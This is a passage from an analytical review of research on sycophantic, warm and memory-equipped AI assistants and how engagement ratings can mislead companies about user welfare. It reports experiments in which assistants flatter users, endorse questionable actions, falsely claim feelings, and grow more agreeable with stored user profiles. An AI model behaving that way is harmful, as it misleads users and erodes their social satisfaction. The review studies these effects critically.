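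The paper's abstract obscures this by stating that an increase of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. The version that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar tension among users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. Users with the longest sessions tended to have fewer sessions, although this was only a correlation.

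The only benefit Irvine and colleagues measured was engagement, which they wanted to increase. Li and colleagues state that engagement is not user welfare, and they advise against using their score to approve a launch. So neither group tested whether engagement benefits users.

A return visit doesn't show that ChatGPT helped someone. OpenAI gives the usual argument for assuming it does, which is that people ChatGPT helps will want it to do more for them and will subscribe for the long term. Even if that is true, people may also return because they weren't helped. One of the company's examples of good use is a person who wants to understand his lab results and gets a clear explanation, with questions to ask his doctor. He may have no reason to open the app again that day. If the explanation had confused and frightened him, he might have come back twice before bed, and the worse answer would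 have scored higher on the six-hour label.

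## A three-week trial of agreeable and neutral assistants

Meta's heart experiment measured only ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) also asked people how they were doing after weeks with a randomly assigned assistant. Participants preferred a sycophantic assistant to a neutral one, but those who used it were less satisfied with their interactions with other people.

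### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched the sample to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They assigned 1,364 people at random to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Participants did not know which version they had.

People with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks, choosing one of 16 topics for each, such as a relationship or a personal habit. The researchers built the topics around questionable actions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because an assistant that approves of everything could do real damage in these cases. Each conversation lasted 7 to 20 turns, and the assistant remembered nothing from earlier ones.

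All three assistants ran on the same November 2024 version of GPT-4o. A system prompt made one of them sycophantic. The neutral assistant took more work, since language models tend to flatter people without being told to. The researchers had the model write a reply with no instruction about stance, then used a second call to a language model to remove any validating language. For the challenging assistant, they also inserted a hidden exchange in which a user asked the model to point out flaws in his reasoning.

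Participants rated their conversations throughout the trial. Every week they also rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to the assistant, and how inclined they were to take it to close friends and family. Other questions covered how much time they spent with people and how satisfying they found it. Before and after the trial, participants completed surveys on topics including whether they felt understood by other people.

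### Better ratings, lower satisfaction

Average satisfaction with real-world social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. A gap of 0.19 points is hard to judge without knowing how much people's scores vary, so researchers often divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is called Cohen's d:

d = (difference between the group averages) / (standard deviation)

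Here d was 0.26, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.73. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated d using the spread of participants' averages over the trial. Averages vary less than single answers, so this makes the effect look slightly larger.

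| What participants reported | Sycophantic group compared with neutral group |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the conversations | Higher |
| Feeling understood by the assistant | Higher, and it rose faster |
| Mood after a conversation | Better |
| Intention to follow the advice | Stronger |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower (5.51 against 5.70, d = 0.26) |
| Preference for close people over the assistant as a source of advice | Weaker by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.33) |
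| Time spent with others | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference |
| General emotional wellbeing | No detectable difference |

People in the sycophantic group still preferred to take a problem to someone close to them, but by a small margin. The shift towards the assistant appeared early and lasted all three weeks. It was associated with feeling understood and finding the conversations helpful, but not with feeling more certain of one's own views.

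Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that satisfaction was lower because friends and relatives, who take more effort to talk to, came to seem less rewarding once the assistant was nearly as good at making people feel understood. In the neutral group, participants felt that other people understood them better than the assistant did, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the difference was only 0.13 points.

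The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself. Statistically, the smaller lead accounts for 41% of the fall in satisfaction, or about 0.08 of the 0.19 points. The remaining 0.11 points were no longer statistically significant, but they may still reflect a real effect, and they are more than the theory explains. The researchers randomised the assistants, not people's feelings about their friends. Someone who quarrelled with her husband in week two, for reasons unrelated to the assistant, might report both that he didn't understand her and that her social life was unsatisfying.

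A simpler explanation is that people had spent three weeks hearing that their friends were in the wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in an extra experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, those with the sycophantic assistant blamed the other person no more than those with the neutral one did, and were no worse at seeing the other side. That counts against the simpler explanation, although 12 conversations might still have that effect.

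### Which version would a company have launched?

If these had been two candidate updates and the company had judged them by short-term ratings, it would have launched the sycophantic one. Asking users to choose between versions would have supported that decision. In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three assistants, unlabeled, for three turns each and pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance.

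Ratings failed as a surrogate for social satisfaction. People rated the sycophantic assistant more highly throughout the trial, so there was no sign reversal like the one at YouTube. Most ratings stayed flat or fell slightly in every group, but ratings of feeling understood rose, and they rose faster with the sycophantic assistant. Extending the test from one week to three would therefore have somewhat strengthened a company's case for the sycophantic assistant, which was the wrong version.

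The stronger inclination to ask the assistant for advice could also have misled the company, because on a product dashboard it would look like growing loyalty. It isn't clearly bad for users, though, since someone whose friends give bad advice may be better off asking the assistant. Users' satisfaction with other people is easier to interpret, because few users would want an assistant that lowered it.

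A surrogate index built by comparing users might not have helped, because cheerful people probably rate both assistants and their friends highly. The index would then have predicted from the better ratings that satisfaction would rise. This correlation is a guess, but other researchers could check it in the anonymised data that Ibrahim and colleagues have published.

Better questions might have made the short-term ratings more informative. In another experiment by the same researchers, 391 people discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic or the neutral assistant and then rated the support they had received. The sycophantic assistant scored higher for recognising their strengths (d = 0.73) and for care and understanding (d = 0.54), but the two scored similarly for practical advice and new perspectives. In the study of 500 people, those who chose the sycophantic assistant often said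 that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

A thumbs-up mixes all of this together, so it favoured the sycophantic assistant. A question about the advice alone would have produced roughly a tie. That would at least have prompted the company to ask where the higher ratings were coming from, but it would not have revealed the lower social satisfaction.

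One early question did point in the same direction as the later result. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people talk through a problem with one of the two assistants and then imagine discussing it with a particular friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.27). A company could ask such questions on the first day of an A/B test, but nobody has shown that the answers predict a person's satisfaction weeks later. Feeling that one has talked enough may also just mean that the conversation went well.

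The study of 500 people makes OpenAI's promise to let users choose between personalities look less useful. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such options are unlikely to be sufficient, since just over half of the people who had tried the alternatives still chose the flattering one. The options may still help the others.

### How much weight can the trial bear?

The case against ratings rests on one outcome out of many. Ibrahim and colleagues named four primary outcomes in advance, and only the preference for AI over close people differed reliably between the sycophantic and neutral groups. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, though they had also registered it before the trial. Their statistical correction accounts for comparing the sycophantic group with several others within a family of hypotheses, but not for everything else the surveys measured. Among 20 outcomes on which nothing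 has changed, about one should differ significantly by chance, so this result needs to be replicated.

The conclusion also depends on which outcome is measured. A company that tested long-run benefit by emotional wellbeing would have found no difference between the versions, and could have launched the sycophantic one because people liked it more. Time spent with others did not fall either. Ibrahim and colleagues infer that people's perceptions of their social lives changed but their behaviour did not. That would make the harm milder than withdrawal from friends, at least over three weeks. The changed perceptions could also be an early stage of withdrawal, but the trial was too short to tell.

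All of these outcomes are self-reports. The trial has no record of whether anyone called his sister less often, or whether a friendship ended.

The difference between the assistants was probably larger than between two successive updates of a real one. A company usually replaces a somewhat sycophantic model with one that is slightly more or less so, while the researchers compared a model told to flatter with one whose replies had all validation removed. Removing the validation may also have made the neutral assistant stiff to read, which would lower its ratings for reasons that have little to do with sycophancy. The researchers also chose topics that would bring out the difference, and most people ask assistants about many things besides whether to end a friendship. If a real update had a tenth of the effect, a company would need about a hundred times as many participants to detect it.

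Other features of the trial could make it understate the effects of everyday use. Participants had only four conversations a week, fewer than someone who confides in an assistant every night. Real assistants may also remember what a person told them last month, but the ones in the trial didn't. The effects were no stronger among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI, so the researchers suggest that sycophancy may affect the typical user and not just the vulnerable. But a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate difference between such groups.

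The trial can't show how sycophancy affects retention. Participants earned about $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus for completing all 12 sessions, so they had a reason to return even to an assistant they disliked. This kept the amount of contact similar across groups, which makes their outcomes easier to compare. But after a real launch, people may spend more time with a version they enjoy, and the trial leaves out that effect.

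With these reservations, the trial supports the claim that ratings and a later outcome can move in opposite directions when a model becomes more sycophantic, though a single trial can't show how often this happens.

### What a single conversation can do

The Stanford experiments on flattery that Tom's Guide described had already found a similar conflict within one sitting. Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported two of these experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and added a third before *Science* published the paper in March 2026.

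In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns. One version endorsed what the user had done about as often as leading commercial models did, and the other disapproved. People who got the endorsement felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as 9% better and said they were 13% more likely to come back with a similar question.

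Cheng and colleagues found that people also trusted the sycophantic assistant more, and often called it "objective" or "honest" when it was only repeating their own view. A company that asked users early on whether they trusted the answers might therefore have favoured the sycophantic assistant too.

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a written conflict and read a reply about it. They separately varied whether the reply endorsed the user's behaviour and whether its style was warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Endorsement changed people's judgments a great deal, while warmth had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. This supports treating agreement, but not warmth, as a matter of quality. The support is modest because reading one reply about an imaginary conflict is very different from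 talking to a warm assistant about one's own life for months.

None of these experiments had a neutral version, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left one out because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. In the extra experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a sycophantic assistant did not increase blame compared with a neutral one, which suggests that the distinction matters. Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the critical assistant making people more contrite. The result from Ibrahim and colleagues isn't a failed replication, though, because the two teams asked different questions.

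### Compared with what?

In the 2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin raises a broader objection to calling such results harm. The effect of using a chatbot depends on what the person would have done otherwise. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told the non-sycophantic model to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people who decide against asking ChatGPT about a quarrel turn to someone that critical instead. They ask a husband or a friend, who may well take their side more readily than any chatbot, or brood on it alone.

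Cheng and colleagues also report that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Tappin points out that these humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists, not people who knew the user. He accepts that the experiments are good at measuring the effect of more or less sycophancy, but objects that they can't show whether people are worse off for having a sycophantic chatbot available.

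The result can depend on the choice of comparison. Tappin describes an experiment on loneliness in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube, or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as talking to the stranger, and the other two activities did not reduce it. The chatbot looks good compared with YouTube but no better than a stranger. The experiment did not include an evening with friends, which might have reduced loneliness much more than the chatbot did.

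The objection has less force for a company deciding whether to launch an update. Its users will have either the old model or the new one, so the old model is the right comparison. Suppose the trial had included a group with no AI, and that group had scored 5.40 on social satisfaction. Both assistants would then have raised satisfaction, the neutral one by 0.30 points and the sycophantic one by 0.11. If the group had scored 5.80, both would have lowered it, the neutral one by 0.10 points and the sycophantic one by 0.29. In both cases the neutral version is better by 0.19 points, so a company choosing between the two should launch it.

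The trial's no-AI group doesn't provide the missing figure needed to claim that sycophantic assistants damage people's relationships. This group took only the first and last surveys, while the satisfaction result comes from questions that the other groups answered during the three weeks. In *New study*, the psychology newsletter Techno Sapiens warns that the paper has not been peer reviewed, but it also reports that people in "the AI condition" became less satisfied with human interactions, when the result actually compared two kinds of AI.

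Ibrahim and colleagues describe a comparison with the no-AI group for only one outcome, wellbeing, and that result points in the opposite direction. People who used an assistant had slightly better wellbeing than people who did not, though the researchers call this only suggestive. They found no sign that the sycophantic assistant affected wellbeing differently from the other two.

The no-AI group is close to what Tappin asks for in one way. Its members had no task, so they carried on as usual, which for some presumably included asking ChatGPT for advice. But the lack of a task also makes the small benefit hard to interpret, because the other groups spent 12 sessions thinking about their problems, and writing in a diary might also have made them feel better. Dropout was also higher among people with an assistant, nearly 16% of whom did not finish all 12 sessions, while 10% of the no-AI group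 missed a survey. If people who found the conversations unpleasant were more likely to leave, the results from those who remained would make AI look better than it was, although the researchers used a statistical method that tries to correct for missing answers.

Tappin's question applies to updates when a new version changes how much people use the assistant. Everyone in the trial had the same 12 sessions, but in a real launch, a more flattering version might replace some of a user's calls to her sister as well as some conversations with the old version. Its effect would then depend on how valuable those calls were. Tappin adds that the alternatives also change as assistants spread, because the friend someone would have phoned may be busy talking to a chatbot.

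## A four-week trial of ChatGPT, and studies of memory and personalisation

In the three-week sycophancy trial, everyone with an assistant had the same 12 conversations. In an earlier trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people decided for themselves how much to use ChatGPT. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that those who used it more had worse outcomes after four weeks. Because the amount of use wasn't randomly assigned, the trial doesn't support tracking time spent as a way for a company to watch for harm.

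### Two versions of one result

The trial had 981 participants, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and to one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). That makes nine groups of about 109 people. Participants reported on four outcomes: loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (use that resembles an addiction).

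The first version of the paper, from March 2025, described several effects of these conditions, which MIT Media Lab and OpenAI summarise in their joint post *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*. Voice was linked to better wellbeing when people used it briefly, but to worse outcomes when they used it for a long time each day. Personal conversations were linked to more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, to less dependence and problematic use. Non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially in heavy users.

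Fang and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025. The new version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Its main remaining finding is that heavier use correlated with worse outcomes.

The participants were the same, so the change must lie in the analysis. The wording of the early claims suggests a likely reason. Most of them concern people at a particular level of use, such as those who used voice briefly, and participants chose that level after the researchers assigned them to a group. Random assignment makes the voice and text groups comparable only as wholes, so heavy voice users may differ from heavy text users in ways unrelated to the assignment.

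An invented example shows how this can produce an apparent effect where there is none. One group of 500 people uses text and another group of 500 uses voice, and neither mode changes how lonely anyone is. Each group contains 100 lonely people, who score 4 on a loneliness scale, and 400 others, who score 2. In the text group, 20 of the lonely people and 80 of the others become heavy users. Lonely people particularly enjoy the voice, so in the voice group 60 of them become heavy users, as do 40 of the others.

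| Average loneliness | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Light users (400) | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Heavy users (100) | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Everyone (500) | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Voice appears to help people who use it a little and harm those who use it a lot, as in the first version of the paper. The bottom row shows that it had neither effect. This shows why the comparison of whole groups deserves more trust, though it doesn't prove that the early findings arose in the same way.

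A non-significant result doesn't rule out a real effect. Each mode had about 327 users, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations between two modes, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for people's starting levels. The trial therefore gives some reassurance about large average effects of a more engaging voice, but little about small ones. It also compared versions of ChatGPT with each other, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all is good or bad for people.

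### What heavy use can and can't reveal

The correlation between use and poor outcomes has at least three possible explanations. Long hours with a chatbot could make people lonelier, perhaps by replacing time with friends. Lonely people could turn to the chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to. Or something else could cause both, such as moving to a new city for work and having empty evenings and no friends nearby.

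A longer study found signs of the first two at once. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. Following the same people helps to establish which came first. But a divorce could lead someone to use a chatbot in March and leave her lonelier in September, even if the chatbot had no effect.

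If use causes loneliness, an update that raises time spent by 10% probably does some harm. If loneliness causes use, the extra time may come from people who were already lonely, and the update may even comfort them. The correlation is the same in both cases, so on this evidence time spent can't serve as a surrogate for harm. A company also can't assume that an update is safer because people spend less time with it. To estimate the effect of use, researchers would have to vary it at random, for example by giving some people a lower daily limit.

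Heavy use may still help a company decide whom to study. In a separate analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, OpenAI found that emotional conversations were rare and made up a large share of use only for a small group, even among the heaviest users of its voice mode. MIT Media Lab warns that averages across the platform may hide what happens to such a group. A company could survey heavy users more often, on both the old and the new version, provided it chose them by their use before the test. Choosing them by their use during the test would repeat the problem in the table.

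### Warmth over four weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) kept the conversation schedule fixed and varied the assistant's personality. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census, to talk with an assistant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some participants got a "relationship-seeking" assistant, which joked, claimed to have its own feelings and experiences, and showed personal interest in the user. Others got a cold, formal one.

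The assistants all used the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1. While a language model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector, v, a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking replies, and added a multiple of it:

new internal state = original internal state + λ × v

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Its behaviour is most relationship-seeking at +1 and most relationship-avoiding at −1. The five versions in the trial covered this range. The method gave the researchers finer control than a written instruction would have, and participants could not easily change the model's assigned personality through conversation.

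After each conversation, participants rated the assistant from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the relationship-seeking versions, and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones as people got used to them. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two at any stage.

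A company that judged warmth by first impressions would have got the direction of the effect right but overestimated its size almost threefold. If the gap had kept closing at the same speed, it would have disappeared after about 32 sessions, in the seventh week. But people's reactions to something new often level off, so we can't tell from the trial whether the warm versions would eventually have become less popular than the cold ones.

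Other measures moved the opposite way. Kirk and colleagues draw on a distinction in psychology between liking an experience and wanting more of it. One can occur without the other, as in some addictions. Every week they asked participants how sad they felt when conversations ended. Users of the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness, and the difference grew over the month. They were also nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

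The increase in sadness is the weaker of these findings. Most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the assistant, so it may partly reflect the study ending. The researchers also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant. Overall, 44% did so, but the rate did not differ significantly between the warm versions as a whole and the cold ones.

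Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. In 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. If both trends were unrelated noise, about a quarter of people would fall into each of the four categories, so the comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. The evidence for this difference is modest (one-sided test, p = 0.025), and the pattern isn't a clinical diagnosis.

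Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimated difference was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. For social health, which covers loneliness and social connection, the interval was −0.02 to 0.10. These narrow intervals make a large average harm or benefit over four weeks unlikely.

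This gives some further support to treating warmth as an ordinary product change, since Kirk and colleagues found no social harm like that in the sycophancy trial, though their measures were broader. But some of the warmth came from false claims to have a human life. After a month, people with the warm versions also believed more strongly that AI systems are conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. A second trial, in which 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions a month later, found no significant effect on such beliefs. A company would probably not see such a change in a short test, even if it asked people whether they thought AI systems were conscious.

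Ratings and attachment both peaked at about λ = 0.5 and were lower for the warmest version. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their model at λ = 0.28. A company that made such a model moderately warmer could therefore expect better ratings and more attached users, but the trial found no sign that those users would be healthier.

The subject of conversation had a small effect. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or UK policy. After a month, emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the first group than in the second. Compared with people who had talked to the assistant only once, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was better off. The researchers suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed a benefit they could have had elsewhere. But people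 weren't randomly assigned to have one conversation or a month of them, so we can't be confident about the effect of the amount of use, even with a trial this large.

### Memory and the need for a control group

Kirk and colleagues also gave half of the assistants access to the user's earlier conversations. Participants rated these assistants' memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the others. Memory had no detectable effect on how much participants liked the assistant or on their health, but it made them see the assistant as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool.

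*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial that focused on personalisation. The 992 participants included in the analysis talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. About a third, chosen at random, used a chatbot that kept nothing from one day to the next. In the memory group, the chatbot received a growing summary of the person's earlier sessions. In the survey group, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire that all participants had completed beforehand.

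People in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to see it as more competent and more useful. By the paper's estimates, closeness rose between the first day and the fifth by about 0.7 points in the group with memory and about 0.6 points in the group without any personalisation. The difference was not significant, and average closeness over the five days was almost the same, at 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without. If a company had given memory to everyone and compared the first day with the fifth, it might have credited the new feature with the rise.

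Akbulut and colleagues attribute the shared rise to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the topics also changed from day to day, and everyone in the trial used a chatbot. The rise also occurred in the control group, so personalisation wasn't needed for it, but its cause remains unclear. The direction of such trends is also unpredictable. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, participants in every condition felt less understood over the month, so a before-and-after comparison would have made any new feature look bad.

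The same caution applies to one of the paper's own findings. After five days, people in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Akbulut and colleagues see this as consistent with the sycophancy trial, where people's preference for asking someone close to them weakened. But this study only compared people's answers before and after, and it had no group without a chatbot. Answering the same questions a second time, or spending a week thinking about difficult relationships, might have changed people's answers anyway.

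The comparison with the survey group is more reliable because it is randomised. People in the survey group ended the study significantly more comfortable asking experts for advice than the control group, and possibly more comfortable asking friends too. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people don't treat it as a replacement for a person, but the trial did not test this explanation.

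In the first session, people in both personalised groups were also less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so memory can't have caused this. But it already had instructions on how to personalise its replies, which probably changed its manner. A company that adds memory to an assistant will usually change its instructions too, and a simple test of the feature can't separate their effects.

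Over the five days, the number of personal disclosures in people's messages grew faster in the memory group than in the control group. When asked, people in the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate. In a final task, they also accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. These behavioural results are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of outcomes they examined. Still, the results suggest that surveys alone can miss changes that show up in what people write.

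Akbulut and colleagues found that personalisation made no difference to most of what they measured. But the chatbot had only five days to learn about each person, and the researchers had rewritten its instructions to stop it escalating the emotional content of conversations, as it sometimes had in a pilot. A commercial assistant with two years of a person's history and less carefully written instructions could have different effects.

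### The same model with a longer history

Memory can also change how a model behaves, whether or not its users notice. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 US college students to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's exchanges in one continuous conversation. Students sent 90 messages on average, and the average conversation reached about 34,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

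The researchers then gave five models new questions in which someone described a personal conflict and asked for advice. Each model answered with no history, with a student's conversation, with a model-written profile of the student based on that conversation, and with an artificial conversation. Another language model judged whether each reply suggested that the person asking had done anything wrong. If it didn't, the reply counted as agreement.

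| Model | Change in agreement with a stored profile |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +33% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | +16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | No significant change |

Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when it had the full conversation instead of the profile. Agreeableness rose by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro with the artificial conversation. A model may therefore become more agreeable partly because the text before the question is long, not only because that text contains information about the user.

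In a second test, on political explanations, the students rated how well replies reflected their own views. Replies moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least roughly for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%.

The study is small, and all the students were at US colleges. All the histories came from conversations with GPT 4.1 Mini, so the other models were given conversations students had had with a different chatbot. Jain and colleagues measured the models' replies, not the effects on students. More agreement isn't always harmful, since knowing more about someone can make it clear that she did nothing wrong. But the questions had nothing to do with the students' own lives, so a profile should have given a model little reason to find less fault. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that developers can avoid the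 problem, although a result from one model doesn't show how.

An update can therefore pass a sycophancy test at launch and behave differently a few months later, with no further change to the model. In an invented example, an old and a new model each endorse 20% of bad plans when they know nothing about the user. With a stored profile, the old model endorses 22% and the new one 29%. A test that starts every conversation from nothing finds no difference. If 30% of users have a profile in the first week and 90% have one after six months, the difference across all users is

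first week: 0.3 × (29 − 22) = 2.1 percentage points

sixth month: 0.9 × (29 − 22) = 6.3 percentage points

A live A/B test is better than a test on blank conversations because many existing users already have a history, but they built up that history with the old model. If people tell a new model more about themselves, as they may have done with the memory-based chatbot at Google DeepMind, their profiles will become more detailed over the following months, and the model may become more agreeable in response. A one-week test would end before much of this could happen.

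OpenAI said in May 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. A company can check for this before launch by running its sycophancy test with and without stored profiles, using histories of different lengths, but this test can't measure the effect on people. Kirk and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues found few effects of memory on users, but they did not report whether memory had made their assistants more agreeable. The three-week sycophancy trial varied how agreeable the assistant was, but not its memory.

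## Proposals for tracking what happens to users over time

The trials of assistants followed volunteers for about a month at most. Companies could learn more by tracking their own users, some of whom will stay for years. Anthropic already searches its users' conversations for signs of possible harm. Researchers have proposed also following the same people over time and using what happens to them to evaluate or train new models.

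### Anthropic's search of its logs

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade her that the forest is scrubland, push her to rank jobs above wildlife when she otherwise wouldn't, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view.

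Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some of these, Claude wrote romantic messages for a user across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with instructions on when to send them, and the user appeared to send them almost word for word.

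Anthropic also keeps conversations that users chose to rate. Among these, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits the results of the sycophancy trials but is weaker evidence, because people discussing a romance may give higher ratings than people fixing a spreadsheet, whatever the assistant writes. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and can serve as a reward signal. They used artificial prompts, so differences between real users could not affect the result. Although Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

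The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the new models caused the rise. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more. A holdout group kept on the older model could have shown whether the rise happened there too.

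Logs have a more basic limit, because the harm usually happens outside the conversation. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom records what the user did next. Privacy restrictions also limited them to one transcript at a time, so they couldn't follow a person across conversations. They did find some people who told Claude they regretted sending a message it had written, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". But someone who loses a friend over such a message may never mention it to the assistant, and may stop using it altogether.

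Counting only the regrets that users mention to the assistant could even make a worse model look better. In an invented example, 1,000 people send a message that the old model wrote for them, 100 regret it, and 20 of those tell the assistant. With a new, more flattering model, 150 out of 1,000 regret it, but only 15 tell the assistant because it keeps assuring people that the message was fine. Recorded regrets fall by a quarter even though actual regrets rise by half. The company would have to ask people directly to detect the increase.

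### Three proposals

Three proposals would collect more of the missing information. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls for language-model researchers to measure how people change as they use the models. It asks for measures of behaviour change, long-term datasets, and training methods that use both. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026), a position paper, focuses more on the evidence a company should have when it deploys a system. The most detailed rules are in *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group that the Knight-Georgetown Institute in Washington convened. It covers recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see in feeds, search results, shops and streaming services.

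| Proposal | What to measure | Who would do it | How often | Decision it would inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Changes in wellbeing, thinking, beliefs and relationships | Researchers, with data from companies or from users who donate it | Repeatedly over long periods, with no fixed interval | How to train a model, and when it should adapt its behaviour to protect a user |
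| Li, Jiang and Liu | The assistant's behaviour, patterns of use and user outcomes | Companies and independent researchers | At the start and repeatedly afterwards, with no fixed interval | Whether the evidence is good enough for the role in which a company offers the assistant |
| Moehring and colleagues | Retention, users' accounts of their experiences, and harms or benefits such as wellbeing | Platforms, with an outside auditor | Continuously, with a new holdout each year and retention measured at, for example, 1, 6 and 12 months | Whether a year of changes has made the product better for users |

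Only *Better Feeds* has a timetable that a company could adopt without changes. The other two explain what a company should measure and why.

### Following the person

Mitchell and colleagues give an example of why tests of single conversations are not enough. Someone who mentions signs of mental health trouble ten times in one conversation may just be exploring the subject, but someone who mentions them once a week for ten weeks may be becoming ill. The amount of text is similar, but a test that scores each conversation separately would count the weekly mentions as ten minor remarks and miss the pattern.

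Mitchell and colleagues would start with questionnaires that psychologists have validated, on subjects such as loneliness, reliance on technology, mental effort and sense of purpose. Researchers are also trying to have a model estimate the answers from what people write, which would be much cheaper than surveying them. Mitchell and colleagues accept such estimates only as weak approximations. A person who never mentions a symptom may still have it, and many existing measures have a Western bias.

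They compare three ways of collecting the data:

| Method | Main strength | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
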